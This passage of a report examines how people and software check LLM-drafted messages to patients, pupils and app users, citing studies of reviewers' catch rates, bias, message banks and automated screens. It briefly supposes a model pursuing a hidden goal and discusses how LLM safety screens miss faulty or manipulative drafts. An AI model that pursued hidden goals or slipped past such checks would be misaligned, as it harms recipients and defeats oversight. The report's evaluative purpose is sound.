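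It is unclear from the published accounts what the contract allowed. Either way, the trial and the transcript reviews covered a version of Tessa that could send only prewritten replies, so they were no longer evidence about the version people were using. A clinic that approves a messaging system faces the same risk whenever its supplier changes the model or adds a feature. NEDA and Cass both knew about the snack complaint seven months before Maxwell's conversation, so both had reason to check what replies Tessa could now send.

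### Errors in drafted replies to patients

Tessa is a single case, and the number of harmful replies it sent is unknown. The best counts of errors come from hospitals that have tested LLMs for drafting replies to patients. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first such tests, run in Boston in 2023. The researchers used GPT-4 to invent 100 cancer cases, each with a message from the patient, and an oncologist corrected the cases to make them realistic. GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each message. Six radiation oncologists each edited 26 drafts and answered questions about them. This gave 156 assessments of the 100 drafts, because 56 of the drafts went to two doctors.

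The oncologists considered the draft acceptable without changes in 91 of 156 assessments (58%). They thought that sending it unedited could cause severe harm in 11 assessments (7.1%) and death in one more (0.6%). The abstract of the study's preprint, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (2023), gives the severe-harm figure as 11 of 156, or 7.7%. That percentage fits the 12 assessments of severe harm or death combined, which the journal version reports separately.

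Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was or failed to convey it; few contained bad medical facts. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, the usual fault was not telling the patient to seek immediate care. Although the drafts averaged 169 words, against 34 for the replies the oncologists wrote themselves, they contained less about coming in to be seen and more education and self-care advice.

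GPT-4 is several generations old, and the patients were invented. The oncologists also did not rate the safety of their own replies, so the 7% rate of dangerous drafts does not by itself show that an LLM is worse than the doctor it would replace. Doctors make mistakes too. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, which used real questions about radiotherapy, a reviewer judged 8 of an LLM's 50 answers (16%) and 19 of 150 clinicians' answers (13%) potentially harmful. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few answers the test could easily have missed a real difference.

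What counts as harmful is also partly a matter of opinion. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, three physicians in the relevant specialty checked each of 100 answers by ChatGPT. At least one physician flagged 16 of the answers as potentially harmful, but only one of the three did so for 15 of them. Patients rated the flagged answers as highly as the rest for usefulness and empathy. An app that relied on its users to report bad advice would probably miss answers like these.

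Other tests have produced very different rates. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In one, urologists found 47% of GPT-3.5's replies acceptable. In another, eye specialists judged between 54% and 90% of GPT-4's replies appropriate, depending on the subspecialty. The studies used different models, questions and definitions, so an average of their rates would mean little. Some also found problems with tone. Physicians in one hospital complained that the drafts were too nice, and researchers who tested GPT-3.5 on 50 angry or upset messages concluded that its drafts could make an emotional exchange worse.

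*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Dartmouth, examined what LLM drafts contain instead of asking doctors to rate them. It used 146,000 real exchanges between patients and clinicians from one hospital's online portal, 144,000 to train models and the rest for testing. Software sorted the sentences in the clinicians' replies and the LLMs' drafts by theme. The table shows the share of replies that contained each theme, with the LLM figures averaged over three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

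| Theme | Clinicians | LLM with minimal instructions | LLM told about the themes | LLM trained to follow the themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assessment, such as explaining a result or a likely cause | 34% | 89% | 94% | 28% |
| Treatment or test plan | 19% | 82% | 79% | 31% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% | 20% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 95% | 99% |

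With minimal instructions, the LLMs in a Dartmouth study nearly always told patients what was going on and what to do, and rarely asked questions. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said in Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* that a clinician whose patient reports pain will usually ask when it started and how bad it is, while an LLM tends to go straight to the cause.

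Seegmiller and colleagues warn that this habit can lead to over-diagnosis and over-treatment. Their figures make that likely but do not measure it, because nobody counted the wrong diagnoses in the drafts. Even telling a patient that their iron level is normal counts as an assessment, and it may be correct and welcome. The clinicians' replies are also an imperfect standard. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft of another's, the content matched slightly less well (a score of 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match) than the best LLM's drafts matched the clinicians' replies (0.26).

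The last two columns suggest that the habit can change. When told about the themes, the models asked more questions but diagnosed as often as before. Only further training brought both behaviours closer to what clinicians do.

Asking too few questions may matter even more when messages are unprompted. When Maya writes that she skipped lunch, a nurse would probably ask why, or whether she had eaten since. An app that sends one message a day and takes no reply can't receive an answer. Its advice has to rest on guesswork, which an LLM's confident wording will hide.

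### Differences between recipients

Messages may be less safe for some groups of recipients than for others. The study by Wang and colleagues varied the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI) across invented profiles, each of which included two of the three. Since the questions stayed the same, any consistent difference in the safety of the replies came from the profile. All three characteristics had a statistically significant effect on safety, and BMI had by far the largest. Wang and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin, white women, which would leave other people with less protection.

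A model has some reason to be more cautious with a thin user, because a low BMI is itself a medical warning sign and the profiles stated a goal BMI as well as a current one. But every question came from an eating disorder forum, and a heavier person who asks how to eat less may be just as ill. A model has no similar reason to vary its caution by race. If Maya's profile records a high weight, her app may be more likely to treat a missed lunch as a good thing.

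Pucci and colleagues also found that the safety of replies changed when the prompt mentioned the user's gender or a different eating disorder, and that smaller or more marginalised groups tended to get less safe replies.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues, whose method Wang and colleagues adapted, added short user descriptions to factual questions. LLMs answered less accurately and truthfully when the description suggested weaker English, less education or an origin outside the United States. A pupil who writes to a school's system in his second language may reveal the same things even if the system has no profile of him. However, the study tested answers to factual questions, and the effect on encouraging messages may be larger or smaller.

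Liu and Liu cite a review in which 10 of the 11 studies that looked for racial or ethnic bias in medical LLMs found it, as did 15 of the 16 that looked for gender bias. These counts show that bias is widespread but do not measure how large it is, and they may overstate how common it is because studies that find nothing are less likely to get published. In one example, GPT-3.5 recommended surgery for white patients and more conservative treatment for Black patients whose cases were otherwise identical. A clinician who read only one of those recommendations might have found it reasonable, because the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

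Wang and colleagues did not vary the user's age, so their results can't show whether a model would be more careful with a 14-year-old who mentioned skipping lunch than with an adult who did the same.

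## What human reviewers catch and miss

In pre-delivery review, a person checks the LLM's draft before it reaches Maya. The reviewer has to notice problems ranging from a wrong number to half a sentence about lunch, in text that reads well and is usually fine. Studies of doctors, radiologists and tutors give some idea of how often people catch such problems.

### The reviewer's task

Suppose a health coach reviews the drafts for Maya's app. The coach sees the message praising Maya for sticking to her plan at lunch. The screen may also show her note, step count and earlier messages, or the coach may have to look these up. The coach can approve the draft, edit it, replace it or send nothing. A clinician answering a patient can also ignore the draft and write a new reply.

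Reviewers often can't judge a draft from its text alone. In a test reported by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 drafted replies to messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or another adult had written the message, the model detected this only 76% of the time. A reviewer who doesn't check who wrote the message could approve a sensible reply addressed to the wrong person.

Reviewers also have little time. Tim Burdick, a family physician at Dartmouth Health, told Connecticut Public that patients' messages can add up to roughly 500 a week and keep physicians like him working until 9:30 p.m. If he handled 100 messages each weekday after leaving the clinic at six, he would have about two minutes for each, including time to check the patient's record.

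The person who approves a message usually has to answer for it. According to TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*, researchers who interviewed 40 patients about AI drafts advise hospitals to decide in advance who is responsible for the content. They also advise using software that stops clinicians from sending a draft they haven't reviewed. Such software can check that somebody opened the draft, but not that they read it carefully.

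The catch rate is the share of faulty drafts that a reviewer stops or corrects. Suppose a coach reviews 1,000 drafts, of which 30 are faulty. The coach edits 250 drafts, and ten of those edits fix a fault. The catch rate is 10 out of 30, or 33%, and 20 faulty messages reach users. The coach's employer would see only that the coach had changed a quarter of the drafts, which looks diligent. Calculating the catch rate requires knowing how many drafts were faulty, which nobody knows in everyday use. Researchers can calculate it by planting errors themselves.

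One reason for a low catch rate is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook signs that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. It also raises the concern that LLMs may worsen the bias because their fluent language sounds more certain than it should, though none of the studies it reviewed tested this.

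### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in drafted replies. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics and other sites in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply, and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

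- a misspelt drug name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the errors. Only one corrected all four.

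Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so for each draft at least four physicians must have made edits without correcting the error. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of careful review would have wrongly classed these cases as carefully reviewed.

After reviewing the 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, reviewers might do worse in practice, where serious errors are probably rarer.

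The study could have made the physicians look worse than they are. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians had no history with them and couldn't harm them. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the study didn't measure how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. With 20 people and four errors, the catch rate is a rough estimate, but it should still worry a clinic that relies on its doctors to catch nearly everything.

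Reviewers can do much better under other conditions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians checking such a note usually took part in the conversation it records, so they know what it should contain. They may also spend longer on it. In simulations, editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note. Omissions were still hard to spot. Maya's coach would know about her day only from a few numbers and a short note, and would have much less time.

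### Experience and training

More experienced reviewers might catch more errors. Sánchez describes how Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, and was shown a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

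| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well, so those cases alone would not have revealed the benefit of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. The figures probably overstate how often radiologists would be misled in real screening, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and no patient depended on the result.

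People also overlook what the AI has left out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually high share of errors, but it is relevant to drafted messages because a reviewer reading a draft about exercise may be less likely to think of the chest pain it doesn't mention.

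Training doesn't reliably prevent AI errors from misleading reviewers. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received LLM suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial didn't test whether it helped.

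Reviewers may miss some errors for reasons that have little to do with AI. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled physicians to a similar extent whether it supposedly came from an AI or from a human expert. Messages drafted by a junior colleague instead of an LLM would therefore still need proper checking.

### Supervised tutoring in five schools

The most detailed record of review before delivery comes from education. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is a version of Gemini that Google trained for teaching, and Eedi runs an online maths platform that the schools already used.

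When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. It gave 91 of the pupils a prewritten hint about their mistake. The other 74 had a text chat with a tutor, and the platform randomly assigned the tutor in each chat either to write the messages or to review LearnLM's drafts. LearnLM received the question, the wrong answer and the likely misconception, with instructions to guide the pupil with questions and not give away the answer. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved, edited or replaced every draft, and took responsibility for what the pupil received. They judged each draft by whether they would be satisfied to send it themselves.

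LearnLM produced 3,617 drafts. The tutors approved 74.4% unchanged and another 2% after changing only one or two characters. The paper's summary combines these into a single figure of 76.4%. In most of the one- or two-character edits, the tutor removed or replaced an emoji. The median edit among all 926 changed drafts was 59 characters.

The tutors made 44.3% of their edits to adjust the pace, typically to let a pupil move on after finding the right answer. One tutor described LearnLM's messages trying to "dig a little deeper" while the child was asking to go. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions. The tutors therefore contributed a sense of how each pupil was getting on, which the model lacked.

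The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. In one case, LearnLM drafted a question asking whether a pupil was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2. The tutor changed the 2 to a 3. This corrected a mathematical error, but by the paper's measure the change was as small as deleting an emoji.

The later audit found factual errors in five drafts, including that one, and found no harmful content. The paper gives the error rate as 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts, but the audit covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any error in a draft approved unchanged. Another Gemini model first sorted the edits by purpose and tutors then checked its labels, so the audit itself relied partly on people reviewing an AI's work.

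The tutors may not have missed many errors. If they had caught only a third, as the physicians did, the five they caught would imply about 15 in total, or 0.4% of the drafts. They probably did better than that, because school maths has definite answers and LearnLM had been given an explanation of the correct one. It is harder to put an upper limit on errors of judgement this way, because a tutor who saw nothing wrong with a discouraging remark would have approved it, and nobody would have checked it again.

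The trial also measured learning. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor review | LearnLM compared with human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on second attempt | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) | +1.8 points (−1.7 to +5.4) |
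| Correct on any later question in the unit | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) | +0.4 points (−2.5 to +3.3) |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) | +5.5 points (−1.4 to +12.4) |

The paper calls the last result a clear advantage for LearnLM and puts the probability that it beat the human tutors at 93.6%. "Clear" seems too strong, since the interval is consistent with no difference or a small disadvantage. The comparison also uses only 704 attempts by at most 74 pupils. The analysis adjusts for each pupil's earlier performance but doesn't appear to account for some pupils contributing several attempts. Doing so would widen the interval.

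In the trial, a teacher checked LearnLM's drafts line by line and changed about a quarter of them before pupils received them. No group received unreviewed drafts, so the trial can't show how much the review contributed to any advantage LearnLM had, or what would happen if a school dropped the review because three-quarters of the drafts needed no changes.

### Reviewers' time and workload

Checking a draft may not always be quicker than writing one. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* describes a 2026 study of a drafting tool at Columbia University Irving Medical Center. Patients got their replies 29.5% sooner when clinicians used the tool, but replies overall took 8.6% longer after the hospital introduced it.

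The two figures can both be right, because clinicians decide when to use a draft. They may use drafts for simple requests that they would have answered quickly anyway. The researchers attribute part of the overall delay to reviewing and correcting drafts. The tool also didn't meaningfully reduce after-hours work, which increased for messages that arrived outside clinic hours. Clinicians who used to stop at a fixed time may have answered a few more messages because it seemed easy. The researchers warn that the after-hours data are weak.

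Other hospitals have found that clinicians leave most drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of messages never received a reply, so staff had unneeded text on their screens. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that use was low in live pilots, editing was almost always needed, and time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians still felt that the drafts had reduced their workload.

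A clinician who finds a draft poor and writes a new reply has also caught its faults and protected the patient from them, though this looks the same in usage figures as ignoring the drafts altogether. Discarding a draft is less attractive for Maya's coach, who barely knows her and would have to write an encouraging message from scratch or send her nothing.

How much time a reviewer saves depends heavily on how much of the draft needs changing. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Burdick reports that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He adds that a physician who has to change 75% of a draft may take longer than writing it from scratch, and guesses that edits need to stay below 30% for a substantial benefit. The content being edited matters too. In *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to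 patients*, Xi (2026) summarises a study in which edits to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so common.

Better drafts should reduce the work of editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, drafts from the hospital's existing Epic software scored 2.38, and those from two systems the hospital managed itself scored 1.46 and 1.41. Cao and colleagues did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe. A draft that seems to need little editing may also get less scrutiny, as Biro and colleagues feared.

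In education, the LearnLM Team tried to estimate LearnLM's effect on tutors' capacity after the main trial. Six tutors reviewed its drafts or wrote their own messages, while six others played pupils and kept starting new chats until the tutors could no longer cope. An average chat took longer with LearnLM (5.1 minutes against 3.9), but tutors could manage 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3, or about 41 chats an hour instead of 35. With roughly eight drafts per chat, a tutor working at that rate would have only about 11 seconds to read, judge and possibly edit each one. That may be enough for a one-line question about triangles, but it would leave little time to consider why a pupil had skipped lunch.

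### What a single draft can reveal

The experiments described above planted wrong facts, wrong ratings and omissions. They did not test whether reviewers notice manipulation, so we can't assume the same catch rates apply to it. Whether reviewers notice manipulation depends largely on how it works, because some kinds are hard to detect from any one message.

| Problem | What the draft shows | What else the reviewer needs |
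|---|---|---|
| Guilt or false urgency | Wording that may look suspicious | The facts behind the claim |
| A hidden goal, such as keeping a student past the refund deadline | Friendly advice | The model's instructions and the deadline |
| A bandit that has learned to favour alarming opening lines | One odd opening line | How often the app uses it and how recipients feel afterwards |
| Praise for strictness that builds up over weeks | One ordinary compliment | The recipient's earlier messages |
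| Worse advice for some groups | One reasonable message | Messages to similar people in other groups |

A reviewer is most likely to catch the problems in the first row. Even there, coaches may disagree about borderline wording, as the labellers did in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, so the app's users could be treated differently depending on which coach was on duty.

The tutoring trial is somewhat encouraging about the fourth row. Most of the edits for pace were made because LearnLM had asked another question that was usually reasonable on its own, but too much for a pupil who had already answered several. Tutors noticed because they could see the whole chat and the pupil's growing impatience. This suggests that reviewers can recognise a pattern that develops in front of them over five minutes. Maya's four messages about discipline, however, arrive over almost four weeks, among many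 others, and different coaches may review them. The app would at least have to show the messages she has recently received beside each draft, which would give the coach more to read.

The third and last rows are harder because the evidence is in other people's messages. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warned staff in hundreds of US hospitals about patients at risk of sepsis. An independent study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had used the model routinely without recognising how poorly it performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time, much as a coach reads one draft at a time.

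### Ways to improve review

Designers can make important parts of a draft easier to see. For Maya's message, the software could highlight everything that differs from an approved template and show which words in her note the model used. "You stuck to your plan at lunch" would then appear next to "skipped lunch to stay on track", and the coach would be much more likely to notice that the message refers to a skipped meal.

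Evidence from medical imaging indirectly supports this idea. Sánchez reviews a trial of 685 patients in which software that marked possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez suggests that such marks help because a doctor can check the spot with little effort, whereas checking a fluent conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. But the breast-screening readers did worse when the software failed to mark a cancer. Highlighting could similarly draw a coach's attention away from the rest of the message, and software that compares texts can't highlight advice that is missing from both.

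A written explanation from the model is a less promising aid. Sánchez warns that explanations produced after the fact can increase trust without helping people tell good output from bad. It may be better for the coach to read Maya's note and record whether anything in it is worrying before seeing the draft. This follows Sánchez's description of well-judged reliance, in which clinicians form their own view before they consult the system, but the proposal has not been tested directly.

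An organisation can also plant test errors, as Biro and colleagues did, to estimate its own catch rate. The software would occasionally insert a draft with a known fault, record what the reviewer did and block the draft from being sent. If reviewers caught 14 out of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 85%. A team would therefore need to pool many test results before judging an individual reviewer. The errors should also resemble the faults that matter, because reviewers who learn to look for misspelt drug names may become no better at spotting a message that praises someone for skipping a meal.

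Reviewers who know that some drafts contain planted errors might stay more alert, because faults would be less rare. They might also get annoyed or learn to recognise the test drafts. The measurement would still have some value, but both risks are reasons to keep changing the planted errors.

Limits on volume help because reviewers become less vigilant when they are tired, interrupted or handling heavy caseloads, as Sánchez notes. The easiest way to reduce the volume is to stop producing drafts that nobody needs, such as replies to messages that require none. A team then has to decide how many drafts one person can reasonably review in an hour. Asking reviewers when they feel overwhelmed is unlikely to give a safe answer, because most of the physicians who missed dangerous errors thought the drafts were safe. It would be better to plant errors in the drafts and measure the share that reviewers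 catch at different speeds. If they catch 80% at 60 drafts an hour and 50% at 120, the faster reviewer approves more good messages but lets through five times as many faulty ones per hour.

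## Checks that do not require a person to read every message

When nobody can read every draft, people can approve wording in advance, test the system before launch, read only the drafts that software flags, or read messages after delivery. Each check lets through some faults that another would stop.

### Approved message banks

A message bank protects users by limiting what an app can send. An LLM can write the candidates, but people decide which ones go in. *HIV and Substance Use Reduction for Youth Experiencing Homelessness* (Santa Maria, Businelle and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank built this way for an app meant to reduce HIV infections and drug use among homeless people aged 18 to 25. The team started with 888 messages. Young people with recent experience of homelessness rated 864 of them, and the team discarded the 60 that the raters disliked. The team then gave Microsoft Copilot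 four popular messages on each topic and asked for more like them. They cut the repetitive ones from the 146 it produced, leaving 70, and the young people liked nearly all of these.

If Maya's app worked this way, it could not have praised her for skipping lunch, because nobody would have put that sentence in the bank. But this protection depends on how the messages are selected. Santa Maria and colleagues removed repetitive messages from Copilot's output and then asked people whether they liked the rest, and popularity is a poor test of safety. At an earlier stage of the project, one participant wanted to replace a message about calling someone when stressed with "Smoke a blunt". The raters also had to imagine the situation, so someone who didn't use drugs might be scoring a message about cravings. The researchers had years of experience with this group and wrote or edited most of the bank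 themselves, so they may well have kept dangerous messages out. A less experienced team would have more reason to worry. Christopher Cushing, a psychologist who used ChatGPT to write reminders about asthma medicine, had experts in behaviour change appraise the results. He told Lahiri, Brennan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Eyes on the Black Box*, that people who lack expertise themselves can't see where the model lacks it.

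A bank also can't ensure that the app picks a suitable message. "Going for a walk can help relieve stress" is harmless advice for most people, but not for someone sleeping in a dangerous area at eleven at night.

Messages from a bank fit each person less closely, but this may matter less than designers expect. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of StayWell, a 60-day programme of daily texts, with 1,121 adults. For some, an algorithm chose messages from a bank of 192 to improve their mood. Others received messages chosen at random, and a control group was only asked to rate its mood. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell by about a quarter overall, with no significant difference among the groups. StayWell did not include LLM-written messages, so the trial can't show what those would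 have added.

### Templates that rules fill in

A template system allows a little more personalisation. Staff approve the sentences, and software inserts a date or a measurement when a rule's conditions are met. In *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation*, Roller, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) describe one used at the Charité hospital in Berlin to monitor people with kidney transplants. The team drafted the templates with LLMs and refined them with clinicians. Each night, software applies fixed rules to a copy of the patient database. A systolic blood pressure above 180, for example, produces a message about an abnormal value.

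The Charité's nurses still review every message before it goes out. Their decisions roughly show what would have happened if the rules had sent messages directly. The table covers 22,157 suggestions over 22 months.

| Type of message | Suggestions | Sent unchanged | Sent after editing | Not sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | 4,949 | 90.4% | 7.5% | 2.2% |
| Reminder to enter missing measurements | 14,240 | 77.6% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
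| Warning about an abnormal value | 2,968 | 16.3% | 4.1% | 79.6% |

Clinicians had approved the wording of every template, yet the nurses left four out of five warnings unsent. Often someone had already telephoned the patient, the reading was normal for that person, or new data had arrived since the software copied the database at four in the morning. When nurses edited a warning, they sometimes made it more urgent. Some unsent suggestions may have been good, since the system deletes any not used within five days. Even so, the figures suggest that approved wording is nearly enough for an appointment reminder but far from enough for a message about someone's temperature.

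The nurses' use of reminders about missing measurements rose from around 60% in the early months to over 95%. Roller and colleagues take rising use as a sign of familiarity and trust. The suggestions may have improved, but the nurses may also have started checking them less closely, and we can't tell which from usage figures.

### Testing before launch

A team that wants an LLM to write freely can test a sample of its output against criteria set in advance. King, Banks and colleagues (2026), in *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, developed such a test for a text-message programme that encourages smokers in Utah to contact the state's quitline. They had added a component based on GPT-4o to answer users' questions. The test works as follows:

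1. A model from another company lists 25 topics that users might raise and writes four questions about each.
2. The team puts the 100 questions to the component, at most ten at a time.
3. Three experts independently mark each answer as problematic or acceptable.
4. The component passes if two or more experts object to no more than five answers, and if the experts' judgements agree closely enough.
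5. The team repeats the process with 50 off-topic questions.

King and colleagues define a problematic response as one that gives specific medical advice, recommends a medicine by name, gives advice on quitting without referring the person to the quit services, uses derogatory or biased language, or makes something up. The definition covers both dangers and breaches of the project's own rules, so a response can fail without being harmful. A single expert who sees a serious safety risk can also send a response to the project's leaders, even if the other two experts see no problem.

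In English, the component passed, with 3 problematic answers out of 100 and 2 out of 50. The three mentioned an app outside the recommended services, and the two were too long and slow to return to the topic. In Spanish, only 68 of 100 answers were acceptable, and nearly all the answers about medication failed. The team had supplied only some of the background documents in Spanish. The project's staff had been impressed with the component's answers before the test, but the results stopped them from launching a Spanish version that was plainly worse.

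A pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. With 3 problematic answers in 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The test is also likely to miss rare faults. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a test of 100 has a 90% chance of including none. King and colleagues chose these numbers for practical reasons and acknowledge that no evidence yet supports them. They intend the test for generally healthy people and expect clinics to need a stricter one.

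The content of the questions matters as much as their number. An LLM wrote them, and it might never produce a note like Maya's. The off-topic test mainly requires the component to return the user to its subject, so an answer that steered a distressed person back to quitting smoking might pass. The result also applies only to the version the team tested, as Tessa's upgrade showed. King and colleagues recommend rerunning the test after revisions, with new questions so that the team doesn't merely tune the model to the old ones.

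### A second model as a screen

An automated screen checks each draft just before delivery. In Maya's app, the app would send a second LLM the draft, her note and a list of faults to look for. The second LLM would return a label or a score, and the app would use it to deliver the draft, block it or hold it for a coach.

A screen can make two kinds of error. A miss is a faulty draft that it passes, and a false alarm is a sound draft that it flags. Suppose the app produces 10,000 drafts, of which 1% are faulty. The screen catches 90% of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones:

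| | Faulty drafts | Sound drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A coach would have 585 drafts to read instead of 10,000. At twenty seconds each, that would take about three and a quarter hours instead of 55. Only 15% of the flagged drafts would be faulty, because there are 99 times as many sound drafts as faulty ones, so even a small share of sound drafts flagged by mistake outnumbers the faulty ones.

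Coaches may then approve some of the 90 faulty drafts. If they catch only a third of the errors in the drafts they read, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did, they will stop 30, and 70 faulty messages will reach users. If they read all 10,000 drafts and caught the same share, 67 would get through. The screen would therefore reduce the reading by 94% and let through only three more faulty messages. Coaches might catch more errors in flagged drafts because they know something may be wrong, or fewer because most of the flags are mistaken.

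The app could also replace all 585 flagged drafts with an approved message, without involving the coach. Only the 10 missed faults would then reach users, but 495 people would get a blander text than necessary. This seems a good trade-off for a walking prompt, but it would be a bad one if a flagged draft was a reply to someone who needed help, because a stock phrase about walking would not provide it.

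These results depend heavily on the screen's accuracy, which varies widely. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used GPT-5.4-nano to look for overconfident answers to clinical questions. Judged against three physicians' ratings, the model caught every unsafe answer in the set designed to test this, but correctly passed only 55% of the safe ones. At those rates, a coach for Maya's app would have to read 4,555 of the 10,000 drafts. GPT-5-mini was too lenient in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), rating 61 of 88 conversations as strong when medically trained annotators settled on 42. Because strictness varies this much, a team has to compare the screen's labels on its own kind of message with those of people who know the subject.

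Some faults are also harder to detect than others. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested ASTRA, a screen that uses GPT-5 to check whole conversations between a user and an AI therapist. Clinicians wrote 100 transcripts, some with obvious problems and some with subtle ones.

| What ASTRA had to find | Share it caught | Share of other transcripts it correctly passed |
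|---|---|---|
| A user's thoughts of self-harm | 100% | 100% |
| A user's thoughts of harming others | 94% | 98% |
| A poor AI response to thoughts of self-harm | 74% | 100% |
| A rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate AI remark | 68% | 99% |

ASTRA detected every user in danger but missed about a quarter of the bad responses to them. These percentages are rough because the invented transcripts contained only 20 to 30 examples of most of these problems. The missed responses are still a concern for an app like Maya's, where the hard part is judging the reply. A screen could correctly find no sign of self-harm in her note and then pass a message that praises her for not eating.

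An automated screen needs the facts about the recipient as well as the draft. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in the work of AI agents that handle patients' records and had six LLMs look for them. The LLMs were more reliable when they could see the clinical evidence. MedGemma, which was built for medicine, did worse than a general-purpose model and was the only one of the six to miss dangerous overdoses. LLMs combined with a program that applied fixed rules to the full record caught 97% of the errors. These errors were actions in a record, which rules can check more easily than tone, but the result suggests using ordinary software to check facts and numbers and an LLM to check the rest.

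Screening for manipulative cues could stop wording that treats the recipient unfairly, but a draft without any cues might still strongly influence them. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used such cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

### Passing selected messages to a person

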